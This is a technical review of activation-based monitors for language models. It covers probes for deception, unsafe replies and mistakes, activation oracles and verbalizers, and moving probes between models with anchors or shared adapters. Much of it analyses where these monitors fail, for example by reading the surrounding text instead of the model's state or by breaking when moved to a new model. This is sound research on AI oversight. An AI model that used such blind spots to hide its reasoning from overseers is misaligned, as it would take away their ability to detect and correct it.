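A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all the random labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

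For a deception monitor, an equivalent control would give each scenario in the training data a random label and test on new transcripts of the same scenarios. If the monitor predicts these random labels well, it might also have learned the real ones by recognising the scenarios.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random label makes memorisation the best strategy, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, which suggested it was unselective, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't help with a random task. Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity varies between layers, possibly because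 some layers make a word's identity easier to read. A classifier that reads only the text could also be highly selective, so a control task can't replace a text baseline when testing a monitor.

### Predicting one model's mistakes from another's activations

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of disagreement sets so far. It tests whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's activations do. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered questions from five datasets, three on factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two on mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

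For each watched model, the researchers trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. One probe read the watched model's activations at the last token of the question. Other probes read a different model's activations on the same question but were trained on the watched model's labels. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search and never answers questions.

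On the full test sets, the watched model's own activations had little advantage. For factual questions, probes on another model did as well for two of the three watched models. Gemma's own activations did better for the third, but they were also the best outside predictor in seven of nine factual comparisons, so they may be more informative in general. In mathematics, even probes on the embedding model did as well as probes on the watched model.

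Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models agreed too often for a difference to show. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Llama could predict Gemma's success by predicting Llama's. They therefore scored the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where exactly one model was right. Retraining on these questions would have undermined the test, because a probe could have learned to predict Gemma's success by predicting Llama's and reversing the answer.

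On the factual disagreement sets, probes on the watched model's own activations performed best in all nine combinations of model and dataset, each time by a statistically significant margin. The next table comes from a larger comparison that added Qwen-3-32B. It shows the AUROC of the probe on the watched model minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. The first number in each cell is for all questions and the second is for disagreements.

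| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.017, +0.023 | +0.002, +0.032 | −0.005, +0.016 | −0.014, 0.000 |
| TriviaQA | +0.018, +0.034 | 0.000, +0.018 | −0.010, +0.015 | −0.010, +0.022 |
| HotpotQA | +0.021, +0.025 | −0.012, +0.020 | −0.007, +0.015 | −0.006, +0.015 |

With the stronger competitor included, the advantage on disagreements remained significant for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. There was no advantage in mathematics. On MATH, the difference on disagreements was between −0.011 and −0.004. On GSM1K, probes on other models often did better, although the original disagreement sets had only 142 to 216 questions each.

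For factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about 25% to 40% of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this is where a model retrieves facts from its own memory, which differs from other models' memories. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on the problem's structure, which any capable model can recognise.

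The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of the best other probe's AUROC, which must therefore have been about 0.50, compared with about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. By the same calculation, the original three models' own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.58 on factual disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. Even at the best layer, they reach only 0.53 to 0.59 on disagreements. The watched model's activations contain extra information about its mistakes, but these probes extract too little of it for a usable alarm.

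Part of the advantage may also come from how disagreement sets are selected. If Llama's activations contain a signal for "Llama will get this right", a probe trained on them to predict Gemma's success will use it, because the two models usually succeed together. On disagreements, where only one model succeeds, the signal points the wrong way whenever it is accurate. This lowers the Llama probe's score even if Gemma's activations contain nothing special. Ashuach and colleagues address the objection that disagreements are harder questions, arguing that difficulty should hurt both probes equally. Their argument doesn't cover the selection effect, which hurts only the probe on the other model. The effect still requires at least some models to carry information about their own success that others lack, because otherwise there would be no misleading signal. But it makes the gap between the probes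 a poor measure of how much of this information each model has.

In a further control to test what the probes were detecting, the researchers reduced each question to its nouns and named entities and put these in a sentence of the form "This text discusses X, Y, and Z". They then trained new probes to predict success on the original question from the watched model's activations for that sentence. The new probes' improvement over chance was 53.7% of the original probes' improvement on Mintaka, 75.0% on TriviaQA, 73.5% on HotpotQA and 75.6% on MATH. On GSM1K, which consists of word problems, the new probes performed at chance.

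Much of what looks like a signal for "my answer is wrong" may therefore be a signal for "this is an unfamiliar topic". Familiarity can differ between models, so this is compatible with the advantage on disagreements. But a monitor that relies on familiarity would probably miss a confident mistake about a famous person. The researchers ran this control on the full test sets, so it doesn't measure how much of the advantage on disagreements comes from familiarity.

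### Whose knowledge does a describing model use?

Monitors that answer in words raise another problem, because they are language models with knowledge of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two methods. Patchscopes copies an activation from the watched model into a describing model while the describing model processes a prompt, usually without training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the describing model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle.

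Earlier work had tested such methods on simple facts. For example, the watched model reads a text that mentions a country, and the describing model has to name that country's currency from the watched model's activations. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which an ordinary copy of the describing model received the original text and no activations. Averaged over six such tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT both scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

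They then showed that activations contain enough of the text to make this shortcut possible. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which answered at least as accurately as LIT on four of the six tasks. Success on these tasks therefore can't show that LIT does more than reconstruct the text, though the result doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

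To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the watched model, but not the describing model, on biographies of these people. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but a model that read only the text and had never encountered the people scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people and trained a new watched model on them, LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. Its answers about that model matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. In a third version, with made-up countries and foods, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

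The zero on the third version may understate LIT's ability, because the describing model would have had to produce made-up words it had never seen. Li and colleagues therefore taught the describing model about the made-up world too, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT's accuracy rose to an average of 24%. They then replaced the watched model with one that had never learned about these people. A faithful description would contain nothing about them, yet LIT averaged 27%. Guessing among ten answers accounts for some of this, but LIT was no more accurate when the watched model knew the facts than when it didn't. A linear probe on the knowledgeable model's activations averaged only 25%, so those activations may have contained little of this information.

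Li and colleagues also tried a describing model from another family. When Ministral described Llama's activations, LIT scored between 0% and 20% on the six tasks, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama described its own. The text baseline solves the same tasks without any activations, so the gap mainly shows that Ministral had trouble decoding the text from Llama's activations. It is not strong evidence that a monitor must be a copy of the watched model. The researchers suggest using inputs to which the watched and describing models respond differently, which would be a disagreement set for monitors that answer in words.

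### Text inversion

A monitor can answer a question by reconstructing the words near an activation and responding to those words, as anyone with the transcript could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (ICML 2026) calls this "text inversion". Activation oracles are especially prone to it because their training in *Activation Oracles* includes predicting the text before or after an activation. Such tasks make up about 60% of the training examples, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same experiments.

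The researchers asked the publicly released oracle for Qwen3-32B to explain why the model reconsidered its reasoning at points often marked by the word "Wait". It gave a correct and specific answer in about 10% of 2,300 cases, and in about 5% after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then rewrote some of the earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered for a different reason, but kept the tokens that supplied the activations the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword that appeared just before those tokens.

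In three other tasks, the nearby text did not contain the answer. In the first, the model solved arithmetic problems without written reasoning, and the oracle had to report the number the model was about to produce. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. In the second task, the model had changed its answer to match a user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for recognising this was at most about 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so its true score is probably lower.

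The third task gave the oracle activations for identical tokens in different contexts. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a crucial fact missing. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases in the complete puzzles and 57% in the incomplete ones, and gave the same answer in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases. When the model reasoned about incomplete puzzles in its own words, which could reveal its confusion, the figure rose to 78%.

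This is good evidence that the oracle wasn't tracking whether the puzzle was complete. It is less clear whether a better monitor could have done so. The activations for a neutral phrase may contain little information about a fact missing from the puzzle, and the researchers don't report a probe that separates the two conditions. Without such a positive control, a fixed-text test can't show whether the monitor missed a signal or there was no signal to read.

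The researchers also recommend testing every oracle without activations. They had asked oracles built from Qwen3 what information the model was withholding about subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They already contained the facts from Qwen3, and fine-tuning had apparently weakened Qwen3's tendency to avoid discussing them.

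The oracle did pass one test that text inversion can't explain. The researchers added a vector for the concept "pirate" to the model's activations, at a strength low enough to leave the output almost unchanged. A language model that read the output didn't detect the shift, but the oracle did. But an added vector may be easier to detect than a state that arises naturally. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning a model to have a secret may add a similar constant shift to its activations, which could explain why oracles did so well in earlier tests on such models.

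## Moving a fixed probe to another model through shared reference examples

The reference-example design describes each activation by its distances from a fixed set of texts, called anchors, instead of by the model's own coordinates. Every model processes the same anchors in the same order, so the first number in the new description is the distance from the first anchor for every model. A probe trained on these descriptions can run on any model that has processed the anchors.

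The method comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. With anchors a₁ to a_k, the relative representation of a text x is

r(x) = (s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k)))

where s measures how similar two activations are. Moschella and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between them. Bakker and Louizos use the angle itself:

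s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, an activation of 2,048 numbers and one of 4,096 both become lists of 300 angles. Moving a probe this way requires knowing which activations in the two models belong to the same text. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls this a data correspondence.

Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on text encoders, models that turn text into vectors. They trained classifiers on one encoder's vectors and ran them on another's. On TREC, a benchmark for sorting questions by type, the classifiers averaged an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 75.9 with relative representations and 21.5 with raw coordinates. Those using relative representations scored 88.1 on the encoder they were trained with. The classifiers classified the text by one of its properties, so the experiment did not show whether the method also works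 for a model's own behaviour.

### What angles can and cannot undo

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text lies at (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from each anchor. Rotating the whole space, reflecting it or doubling every length changes the coordinates but not the angles, so a probe that takes only the angles as input gives the same output.

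Suppose a second model stretches the first axis threefold. The anchors move to (3, 0) and (0, 1), the text moves to (3, 1), and its angles to the anchors become about 18 and 72 degrees. If the first anchor is a harmful request and the probe flags anything within 30 degrees of it, the probe flags the text in the second model but not in the first. Yet the second model has lost no information.

Shifting every activation by the same amount causes a similar problem. After adding (1, 0) to all three points, the text is about 27 degrees from the first anchor and about 18 degrees from the second, so it is now closer to the second. Moschella and colleagues assume that training preserves angles, and point out that networks often centre their activations, which removes shifts.

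A probe that reads angles, like any probe, can't separate concepts that a model has merged, but it can in principle handle a difference in value.

The stretching problem has a possible repair. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where x and a now stand for activations, μ is the model's average activation and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Subtracting μ removes shifts. Stretching an axis threefold multiplies that axis's contribution to the product by nine, but it also multiplies the variance by nine, and dividing by the variance cancels the change. In its exact form, this measure is unaffected by any invertible linear map.

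The researchers tested how often a sentence's description in one small language model was closest to the same sentence's description in another. With cosines and randomly chosen anchors, the right sentence was closest 0.3% to 9.9% of the time, depending on the pair of models. With the new measure and anchors that were learned averages of many texts, it was closest 82% to 96% of the time. In separate tests on images, the new measure with random anchors often did worse than cosines, so the improvement seems to require both the new measure and the learned anchors.

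It also needs more data. Performance on images levelled off at about 5 to 15 examples per dimension, which would mean roughly 20,000 to 60,000 texts for activations of 4,096 numbers. Svendsen and colleagues did not test monitors, and matching one sentence among many similar ones requires finer agreement than a yes-or-no judgement, so their result doesn't rule out probes that use plain angles.

### The transfer experiments

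Bakker and Louizos use plain angles and randomly chosen anchors. To avoid deciding which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, they join the activations of all L layers into one long vector,

g(x) = (h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x))

and measure the angles between these vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 131,072 numbers, but the probe still receives one angle per anchor. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer. The researchers don't rescale the layers first, so layers with longer activations count for more. Probes on a single layer, chosen with validation data, did not do consistently better.

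The trivia and safety experiments use six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For trivia, the probes read the last token of a multiple-choice question, before the model answers, and use 300 anchors. For safety, they average over the tokens of the model's reply to prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets, and use 600 anchors. A third experiment uses the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to predict whether the model will solve a problem from MATH. It uses 300 anchors and four models, because several of the original six solved too few problems.

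The researchers treat each model in turn as the new model. Each of the other models has its own trained probe. To choose one without labels from the new model, the researchers test each probe on the validation data of the other source models and take the one with the highest average AUROC. With six models, they test each of the five probes on four other models. They then run the chosen probe unchanged on the new model.

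The next table compares these moved probes with probes trained on the new model itself. The last column is the share of above-chance AUROC that survived the move:

share = (moved AUROC − 0.5) / (own anchored AUROC − 0.5)

| Task | Own ordinary probe | Own anchored probe | Moved anchored probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
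| Correct answer, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The trivia rows show questions with two options. Across the two-option and four-option versions, moved probes kept 90.7% when predicting the correct answer and 99.1% when predicting the option the model was about to choose. They kept 85.0% overall on safety. On MATH, the moved probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

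A control shows that the angles are responsible for the transfer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other. Ordinary probes moved between them averaged 0.480 on trivia and 0.497 on safety, which is no better than guessing. Anchored probes moved between the same two models averaged 0.940 on trivia. On safety they scored between 0.82 and 0.90 in three of four cases, but a BeaverTails probe trained on Mistral scored only 0.429 on Llama. That probe also failed on most of the other models, so the choice of source model matters. Excluding that probe, moved probes averaged 0.811 on BeaverTails.

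Losses are larger at a fixed false-positive rate. With false alarms on 10% of safe replies, anchored probes trained on the new model caught 82.0% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and moved probes caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%. On MATH, where the probe detects correct solutions, recall fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. Flagging at random would catch 10%, so moved probes kept 73% to 77% of the recall above chance on these three datasets. On TruthfulQA, they caught only 34.0% of the positives. Setting the threshold for these tests requires labels from the new model, so the figures exclude any error from keeping the old threshold.

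### Shared answers and the model's own choice

Predicting the correct answer provides little evidence about concepts on which models differ, because the correct answers are the same for every model. The safety task has a similar limitation, because Llama-Guard's labels depend only on the text. Bakker and Louizos include no text-only baseline, and they don't separately score the cases on which models disagree.

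Models do differ in which option they are about to choose, and the published averages allow a rough check of how moved probes handle this. On two-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 55.8% of questions correctly, while the other five models averaged about 71%. Two models choose differently whenever one is right and the other wrong, so the other five must have differed from Llama-3.2-3B on at least 15% of questions on average. A probe that only reproduced its source model's choices would therefore do badly when moved between Llama-3.2-3B and another model. Yet in a version with 400 anchors, moved probes averaged 0.996 over the six models, so they must have scored at least 0.976 on each.

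The moved probes must therefore have read the new model's own choice. This signal is of little use to a monitor, because the model outputs its choice one token later. But the result is direct evidence that a fixed probe can track a concept whose value differs between models.

### Weak models

The poor average on TruthfulQA comes mostly from Llama-3.2-3B. Probes moved to it from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on this dataset. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the accuracy of the model receiving the probes had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well those probes predicted the correct answer.

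An experiment with three sizes of Llama on MMLU shows the same pattern. These are AUROCs for predicting the correct answer:

| | Run on 1B | Run on 8B | Run on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Trained on 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Trained on 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the smallest model works far better on the largest model than on the smallest. One explanation is that such probes partly learn to read which option the model favours. That option is usually correct in an accurate model but often wrong in a weak one, so a probe could read a weak model properly and still be wrong about the answer. The models would then differ in the concept's value, which no adapter would fix.

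Bakker and Louizos suggest another possibility, that probes from larger models rely on finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. The models would then diverge in distinctions or geometry. The 1B model's own probe is weak, so the model may well lack some of the information. Missing information can't be the whole explanation for Llama-3.2-3B, because its own probe finds the correct answer.

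What that probe detects is uncertain. Llama-3.2-3B may represent the truth without using it to answer, or the probe may have learned how true and false options in TruthfulQA tend to be worded. Some of what these probes learn is fragile. Shortening the trivia prompt lowered the AUROC of anchored probes on their own models by an average of 8.1 points (on a scale of 100), and that of moved probes by 1.1.

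Scoring the moved probes only on questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered wrongly would help separate these explanations. A probe that reads which option the model favours should score far below 0.5 on these questions, because it would consistently pick the wrong answer. A probe that can't read the model's geometry should score near 0.5.

### New data and anchor coverage

Probes can also fail when the anchors don't resemble the texts a monitor has to judge. Bakker and Louizos tested this by training probes on one dataset and running them on another, keeping the original anchors. Probes for the correct answer to trivia questions averaged 0.870 with the same model and 0.861 with a different one. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, probes trained on MATH scored 0.753 with the same model and 0.705 with a different one, while an ordinary probe scored 0.630 with the same model.

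The safety probes were less reliable. Those trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.855 on BeaverTails with the same model and 0.796 with a new one. Those trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat scored only 0.702 and 0.651. Most of this loss occurs even when the model stays the same, so differences between models don't explain it.

Differences in how well each dataset's anchors cover the other dataset explain at most part of the asymmetry. Toxic-chat examples lay an average of 69 degrees from their nearest BeaverTails anchor, and BeaverTails examples lay an average of 68 degrees from their nearest toxic-chat anchor. Drawing half the anchors from each dataset narrowed the gap between the two directions and raised recall in the weaker one from 24.9% to 35.5% at a 10% false-positive rate, but it lowered the average AUROC of the selected probes from 0.750 to 0.704. Increasing the number of anchors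 from the same dataset from 100 to 400 barely changed most trivia results and slightly lowered the score for predicting correct answers on TruthfulQA.

### Safety probes on other model families

The researchers then moved probes from the original six models to three models from other families. Predicting the correct answer to trivia questions worked as well as before, with AUROCs from 0.902 to 0.944. The safety results varied much more:

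| New model | BeaverTails, moved | BeaverTails, own | Toxic-chat, moved | Toxic-chat, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails figures are based on very few unsafe replies. These models gave unsafe replies to 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts, or about two to ten replies in a test set of 200. GPT-OSS-20B gave only three, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower its AUROC by 0.33.

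Toxic-chat has around 20 unsafe replies per model, so it is more informative. OLMo-3-7B kept 95% of the above-chance AUROC. GPT-OSS-20B kept 73%, partly because its signal is weak, as even its own probe reached an AUROC of only 0.731. Gemma-3-12B kept 61%, but its results varied so much between repetitions (standard error 0.114) that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Probes for the correct answer transferred well to all three models, so a general weakness in transfer is an unlikely cause. The three models may represent unsafe content with a different geometry from the original six. Or models that refuse most blatant requests may fail in subtler ways, so the label "unsafe" covers different replies from those the probe was trained on. Running every model's probe on the same fixed set of replies would distinguish between these two explanations.

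### Mathematical correctness on GPT-OSS-20B

Transfer fails most clearly on MATH, where probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.787. The angles therefore contain linearly readable information about whether the solution will be correct, but the moved probes don't extract it correctly. This rules out a missing concept as the cause and suggests that the models' geometry differs, or that the coordinates are stretched in a way that angles can't undo.

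Bakker and Louizos mention expert routing as a possible cause. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, whereas the four source models use the same weights for every token. Routing could place similar texts further apart and so change the geometry. But it can't disrupt every probe, because trivia probes transferred well to the same model. The trivia probes read a single token of the prompt, while the mathematics probes average over 128 tokens that the model wrote.

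That difference suggests another explanation. GPT-OSS-20B ran with its reasoning effort set to medium, so its first 128 tokens may have been preliminary reasoning, while the other models had already begun their solutions. The experiment also counts any solution cut off at 4,096 tokens as wrong, which could affect models with longer reasoning more. In either case, the text or the meaning of "wrong" would differ between models, and their geometry might be compatible after all.

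Results from one mixture-of-experts model can't settle the question. It would help to test a second one that doesn't reason at length, and to run GPT-OSS-20B over solutions written by the source models. Fitting a linear map between the models would show whether the problem is only that one model's representation space is a stretched version of the other's.

### Predicting which moves will fail

The new model's accuracy is a good predictor on trivia, but measuring it requires labels. Bakker and Louizos also looked for a warning sign in unlabelled activations. They first showed that models arrange the anchors in partly similar ways. They gave a matching program only the distances among the 600 anchors in each of two models, without identifying the anchors. The program correctly matched 20.7% of them, against 0.16% by chance. Matching worked much better between models from the same family than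 between models from different families.

The similarity between two models barely predicted how well a probe moved between them would work. Agreement between the models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of 0.146 with the moved probes' AUROC, and linear CKA did not predict transfer reliably either. A developer cannot yet predict from unlabelled activations whether a moved probe will keep 95% of its above-chance AUROC, as on Toxic-chat with OLMo-3-7B, or 8%, as on MATH with GPT-OSS-20B.

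## One shared monitor with a small trained adapter for each model

The reference-example design can fail when a model's activation space is stretched, even if the activations contain all the information a probe needs. A trained adapter can undo the stretching without changing the monitor. Most published adapters were trained on text that means the same thing for every model. One exception is a hallucination detector whose adapters are each trained on their own model's mistakes.

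### Translating a probe

Suppose that, for every text, model B's activation is a linear transformation of model A's,

h_B = M·h_A

where M is an invertible matrix. A probe on A computes w·h_A + b. Because h_A = M⁻¹h_B,

w·h_A + b = w·(M⁻¹h_B) + b = (M⁻ᵀw)·h_B + b

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. A probe with weights M⁻ᵀw therefore gives B's activations exactly the scores that the old probe gives A's, and the old threshold still applies.

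In the two-dimensional example, deception is at (1, 0), role-play is at (0, 1), and the probe has weights (1, −1). If B stretches the first axis threefold, deception moves to (3, 0), and the translated weights are (1/3, −1). Deception still scores 1 and role-play still scores −1.

M doesn't have to be square. If B's activations are longer than A's, the probe can still be translated as long as some matrix N satisfies h_A = N·h_B. The translated probe then has weights Nᵀw, and a linear adapter estimates N.

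### A contrast the adapter erases

Suppose the adapter is a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). It maps both deception and role-play to (1, 0), so their difference, (1, −1), maps to (0, 0). No monitor that uses this adapter's output, however complex, can distinguish the two.

The watched model may still represent the two concepts differently, so the adapter alone may be at fault. A developer can check by training a probe directly on the watched model's activations. If that probe can distinguish the concepts but no probe trained on the adapter's output can, the adapter has erased the difference.

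An adapter that outputs fewer numbers than it receives must discard some information. For example, a linear map from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 sends at least 1,024 independent directions to zero. This loss is harmless if those directions hold nothing an operator needs, so it matters what the adapter is trained to keep.

### Building a shared space

Kim and colleagues call their shared space the Universal Activation Bus. They built it from four source models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) and then added OLMo-2-7B to test whether a new model could use the same tools.

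Training requires activations from every model for the same text, but the models split text into different tokens. The researchers therefore cut each text at a point where all four models end a token, and recorded each model's activation for that last token halfway through its network. They collected 1.42 million of these positions from web pages, instructions, code and math problems.

Each activation first goes through a fixed normalisation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts its entries on the same scale, and a whitening matrix then removes most of the correlation between them. If the activations of two equally wide models differ only by an invertible linear map, full whitening reduces the difference to a rotation or reflection, so the adapter has less to learn.

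Each model has its own linear adapter, which maps the normalised activation to 3,072 numbers. A small neural network shared by all the models then turns these into the final shared vector, z. Converting z back into an activation uses another shared network, a linear adapter for the receiving model and the inverse of that model's normalisation. Translating from Llama to Qwen combines Llama's steps for producing z with Qwen's steps for converting z into an activation, so no pair of models needs its own map.

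Training on the source models minimises

L = L_self + L_cross + 0.1·L_contrast

L_self is the squared error after a model's activation has gone into the shared space and back. L_cross is the squared error when one model's activation has to reproduce another's for the same text. L_contrast is a matching task. For text i, it compares model m's shared vector with model n's vectors for a batch of 4,096 texts:

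−log [ exp(cos(z_m(i), z_n(i)) / 0.07) / Σ_j exp(cos(z_m(i), z_n(j)) / 0.07) ]

The penalty is small when the two models' vectors for the same text are much closer together than their vectors for different texts. Without it, a system trained only to make the models agree could succeed by sending every text to the same point.

Adding a model changes nothing that already exists. Only the new model's two adapters train, to minimise

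L_new = L_self + average of ‖z_new(x) − c(x)‖²

where c(x) is the average of the four source models' shared vectors for text x. On new text of the kind used in training, OLMo's shared vector and another model's vector for the same text found each other among 3,600 candidates at least 99.6% of the time.

### Reusing probes

For each of nine concepts, the researchers trained one probe on the shared vectors of all four source models and ran it unchanged on OLMo. These are the AUROCs, with the lowest and highest results for the source models:

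| Concept | Shared probe, source models | Shared probe, OLMo | Separate probes, source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.943–0.964 | 0.970 | 0.933–0.980 |
| Mathematics | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Science | 0.987–0.999 | 0.995 | 0.989–0.998 |
| Factual | 0.991–1.000 | 0.981 | 0.995–1.000 |
| Sycophancy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Toxicity | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.856–0.959 | 0.968 | 0.867–0.938 |
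| Emotion | 0.807–0.888 | 0.863 | 0.806–0.884 |
| Bias | 0.956–0.988 | 0.853 | 0.950–0.990 |

On average, the shared probes scored 0.966 on the source models, slightly higher than the separate probes (0.963), and 0.959 on OLMo. The only clear loss on OLMo is for bias, where the probe has to recognise questions that don't contain enough information to answer. OLMo has no separate probe to compare against, so this loss could come from its adapter or from the model itself.

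The labels describe the texts rather than how each model responds to them, so the results provide little evidence about concepts on which models differ. The "refusal" label separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether or not the model would refuse them. The "sycophancy" label separates two parts of a benchmark rather than flattering answers from honest ones. For mathematics, science, factual questions and toxicity, the positive and negative examples come from different datasets, so a probe can score well by recognising a dataset's style.

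### Reusing a dictionary and a verbalizer

The researchers also trained one sparse autoencoder on the shared vectors, with a dictionary of 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. When two models processed the same text, the overlap between their active features (the number in common divided by the number active in either) averaged about 0.6, or about 24 of 32 features in common. Chance overlap would be about 0.001. Pairs that included OLMo had similar overlap to the others, although the researchers trained the dictionary without OLMo.

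The shared dictionary preserves less of each model's computation than a dictionary trained for that model. The researchers measured this by replacing a model's activation with its reconstruction from the dictionary and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The shared dictionary raised the prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, and the separate ones raised it by 0.06 to 0.13. Both increases are small compared with the 4.5 to 8.7 caused by deleting the activation, but the shared dictionary's increase was two to six times as large as that of the separate ones. Some of the information it loses may be specific to one model.

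A monitor built for one model can also work for others if the shared space translates their activations into that model's coordinates. Kim and colleagues tried this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, built for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple text classifier then used each description to identify which of the nine concepts the original text came from. Its accuracy was 95.3% for Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88.2% to 94.4% for those of the source models and 84.9% for OLMo's.

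OLMo's average includes a near-total failure on sentiment. The classifier recognised only 3 of OLMo's 50 sentiment examples (6%), compared with at least 86% of the examples for every other concept. Yet the shared probe detected sentiment in OLMo with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information had reached the shared space. It was lost either in the translation into Qwen2.5-7B's coordinates or in the description itself.

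### Which models can join

A model must pass the compatibility test to share the monitor. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each model to Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 text positions, then looked for the right match among 4,096 new ones. The four models they kept scored between 98.6% and 99.6%. Five others (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) failed, scoring between 0.1% and 4.7%. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference gave the same two groups.

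Two models can pass the test without encoding nearly the same information. For the models that passed, the linear maps to and from Llama explained only 35% to 44% of the variance in the activations. Identifying a text among 4,096 requires only enough shared information to tell it from the rest. The unexplained variance may include noise, nonlinear relations, and distinctions that only one of the models encodes.

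Failing the test doesn't rule out a shared monitor either. Bakker and Louizos successfully transferred trivia probes to and from Mistral-7B without any adapter, and other researchers have connected Gemma and Mistral models to shared monitors through adapters trained for a particular task. A translation can be too poor to identify individual texts and still preserve one useful direction. The map from Apertus-8B to Llama predicted far worse than always guessing the average, but this could be because a few extreme activation values spoiled the fit rather than because the models lack common concepts.

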